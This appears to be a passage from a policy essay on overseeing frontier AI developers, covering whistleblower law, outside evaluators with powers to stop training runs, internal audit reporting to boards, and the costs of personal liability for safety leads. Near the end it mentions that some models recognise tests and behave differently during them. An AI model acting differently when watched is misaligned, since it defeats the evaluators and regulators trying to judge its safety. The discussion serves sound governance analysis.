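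The RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protection, so staff in New York must rely on the state's general employment law. In Europe, signatories of the code promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about severe risks, and the EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report dangers or violations to federal authorities, Congress or their own managers.

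Even a good whistleblower law protects a safety lead's report but not her position. If the company dismisses her, she can sue, but a court may take years to decide the claim, and meanwhile her successor can approve the release. A rule like the one for European banks would require the company to get its board's approval before dismissing her. The two protections work best together, because a board that approves an unlawful dismissal would then have to expect a lawsuit.

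### Outside evaluators with a desk inside

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-level access. With that access, evaluators could look at a model during its training and talk to the staff who built it, instead of receiving a nearly finished version for a week.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the plan to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues call it a good step but object that it leaves out three things that bank supervision depends on. First, a bank must pay its supervisor. Second, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and both sides know the next step in advance. Third, the supervisor can intervene, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. An evaluator with only a desk and the right to publish is closer to an auditor.

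They propose paying evaluators from a fund to which all the participating laboratories contribute, with an independent body in charge of the money. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to its board, and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. If the first two stages had three days each, an unresolved concern would leave the company within a week. At the end of the process, a person who doesn't report to the chief executive could stop a short list of actions:

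- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a set level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment.

Independent pay matters even if the evaluators are honest. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen millions while Andersen signed its accounts, and that both companies collapsed. They also expect laboratories to find quieter ways of weakening supervisors, such as access rules with growing exceptions or a list of forbidden actions worded so that it never applies. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may have an interest in companies adopting such procedures. Their description of what the promises lack doesn't depend on that interest.

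A contract could create all this without a new law. The paper cites as a precedent the New York clearing house, through which banks settled payments with each other before the United States had a central bank. It examined its members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. Lawmakers later took over much of the task.

The comparison omits an important difference. A bank that lost access to the clearing house would have struggled to do business, while a frontier developer can train and sell models without any evaluator. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a laboratory facing a costly stop might withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. They propose that cloud providers, insurers, investors and customers make supervision a condition of doing business, and that the stop powers take effect only once enough laboratories have signed, so that no company has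 to stop alone. These measures could keep willing companies in the arrangement, but Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that only a law would bind the rest.

### An auditor who reports to the board

Internal auditors work for the company but answer to its board, and they take no part in building or selling the product. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the usual arrangement as three lines. The people who make the product manage its risks, specialists advise and challenge them, and the auditors tell the board whether the first two groups are doing their jobs. Most listed companies use some version of this model.

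At a frontier developer, the safety team belongs mainly to the second line. It would object to a release, while an auditor would check whether anyone had skipped a test or ignored an objection. An auditor therefore has no veto, but she could fix one of the gaps in OpenAI's framework, which doesn't require leadership to tell the directors before a release that it has rejected the advisory group's advice.

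An auditor could also have helped OpenAI's board in 2023, when the directors feared that investigating Altman would alert him. If she had routinely compared releases with the joint safety board's records, she could have reported the missing GPT-4 approvals as part of her ordinary work, and nobody would have had to collect that evidence in secret.

Schuett cites studies of other industries that link internal audit with better internal controls and fraud prevention. As with the bank studies, the link may partly reflect well-run companies doing several sensible things at once. He also thinks auditors could be a useful contact point for whistleblowers. The drawbacks he lists include extra friction, the risk that senior management will capture the auditors, and reliance on individuals who can recognise bad practice.

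Gomez and colleagues discuss what an audit team could examine: the models themselves, the systems around them, such as access controls and monitoring, or the company's decisions, including release approvals and overrides. They judge that auditing decisions costs least and stays valid longest, because governance changes more slowly than models do. It also requires less of the rare expertise needed to test models. Auditing decisions seems the best place to start for a company that has no internal audit, and it would help most in a dispute with leadership.

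Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a company that audited its release decisions once a year would make about three between audits. They suggest combining planned reviews with quick ones when something changes. They also favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists, since a fully external team would be more independent but would raise the risk of leaks.

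The auditor's post needs protection too, or leadership could treat her as it can treat a safety lead. British banks must get a regulator's approval for their head of internal audit. A frontier developer could at least let non-executive directors decide its auditor's appointment, pay and removal. The EU code requires a company to assign the checking to someone but leaves it considerable freedom over who does it and how.

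### What legal backing costs

Personal liability can make people too cautious. A safety lead who could face a ban for approving a dangerous model, but no penalty for delaying a useful one, will be tempted to refuse approval whenever she is unsure. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare her to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. They suggest judging her by how she reached a decision rather than how it turned out, as Britain's "reasonable steps" test partly does. This reduces the temptation to refuse but may also encourage her to collect paperwork instead of evidence.

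Liability may also put off good candidates. HM Treasury reports that several financial firms told the British government that recruits from abroad, particularly from the United States, dislike Britain's system of individual accountability. The firms wanted lighter rules, so they had some reason to emphasise the problem. But the problem could be worse in AI, where few people understand frontier models and those who do can easily find well-paid research jobs that carry no such liability.

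A named officer is also easy to blame. If a chief executive overrules her and the model causes harm, he may say that safety was her responsibility. The bank rules limit this by making him liable for his own part, a protection she would lack under a law that named only the safety lead. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording each override and who made it. A safety lead might be wiser to refuse the title if no such record is kept.

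Compliance work can also take time away from managing risk. Some British firms carried out thousands of individual assessments every year, and several said the resulting certificate had become a formality. The FCA estimates that its October proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year. Large AI companies could afford similar costs, but their experienced safety staff would have to spend time on the forms. Smaller developers would find the costs harder to afford.

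Supervisors can also grow too close to the companies they supervise. They depend on the company for access and often for help in understanding what they see, and many people qualified for the job have worked at an AI lab or hope to. Fixed terms, public disclosure of interests, and a waiting period before a supervisor may join the company can all help. But a long waiting period makes recruitment harder, because a year away from the field can leave someone badly out of date.

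The regulator may know less than the company. Rost argues that oversight depends on an overseer who can evaluate what she oversees, and that this becomes less likely as AI systems become more capable. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so even a regulator with complete access to a model and its training records may not be able to tell whether it is safe. Rost's comparison can't separate this problem from poor institutional design, which regulators could correct more easily.

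Officials' lack of expertise matters most if the law requires them to judge the model themselves. They need much less expertise to check whether the safety lead received the test results on time, whether the directors heard her objection before the launch, and whether the directors approved her removal.
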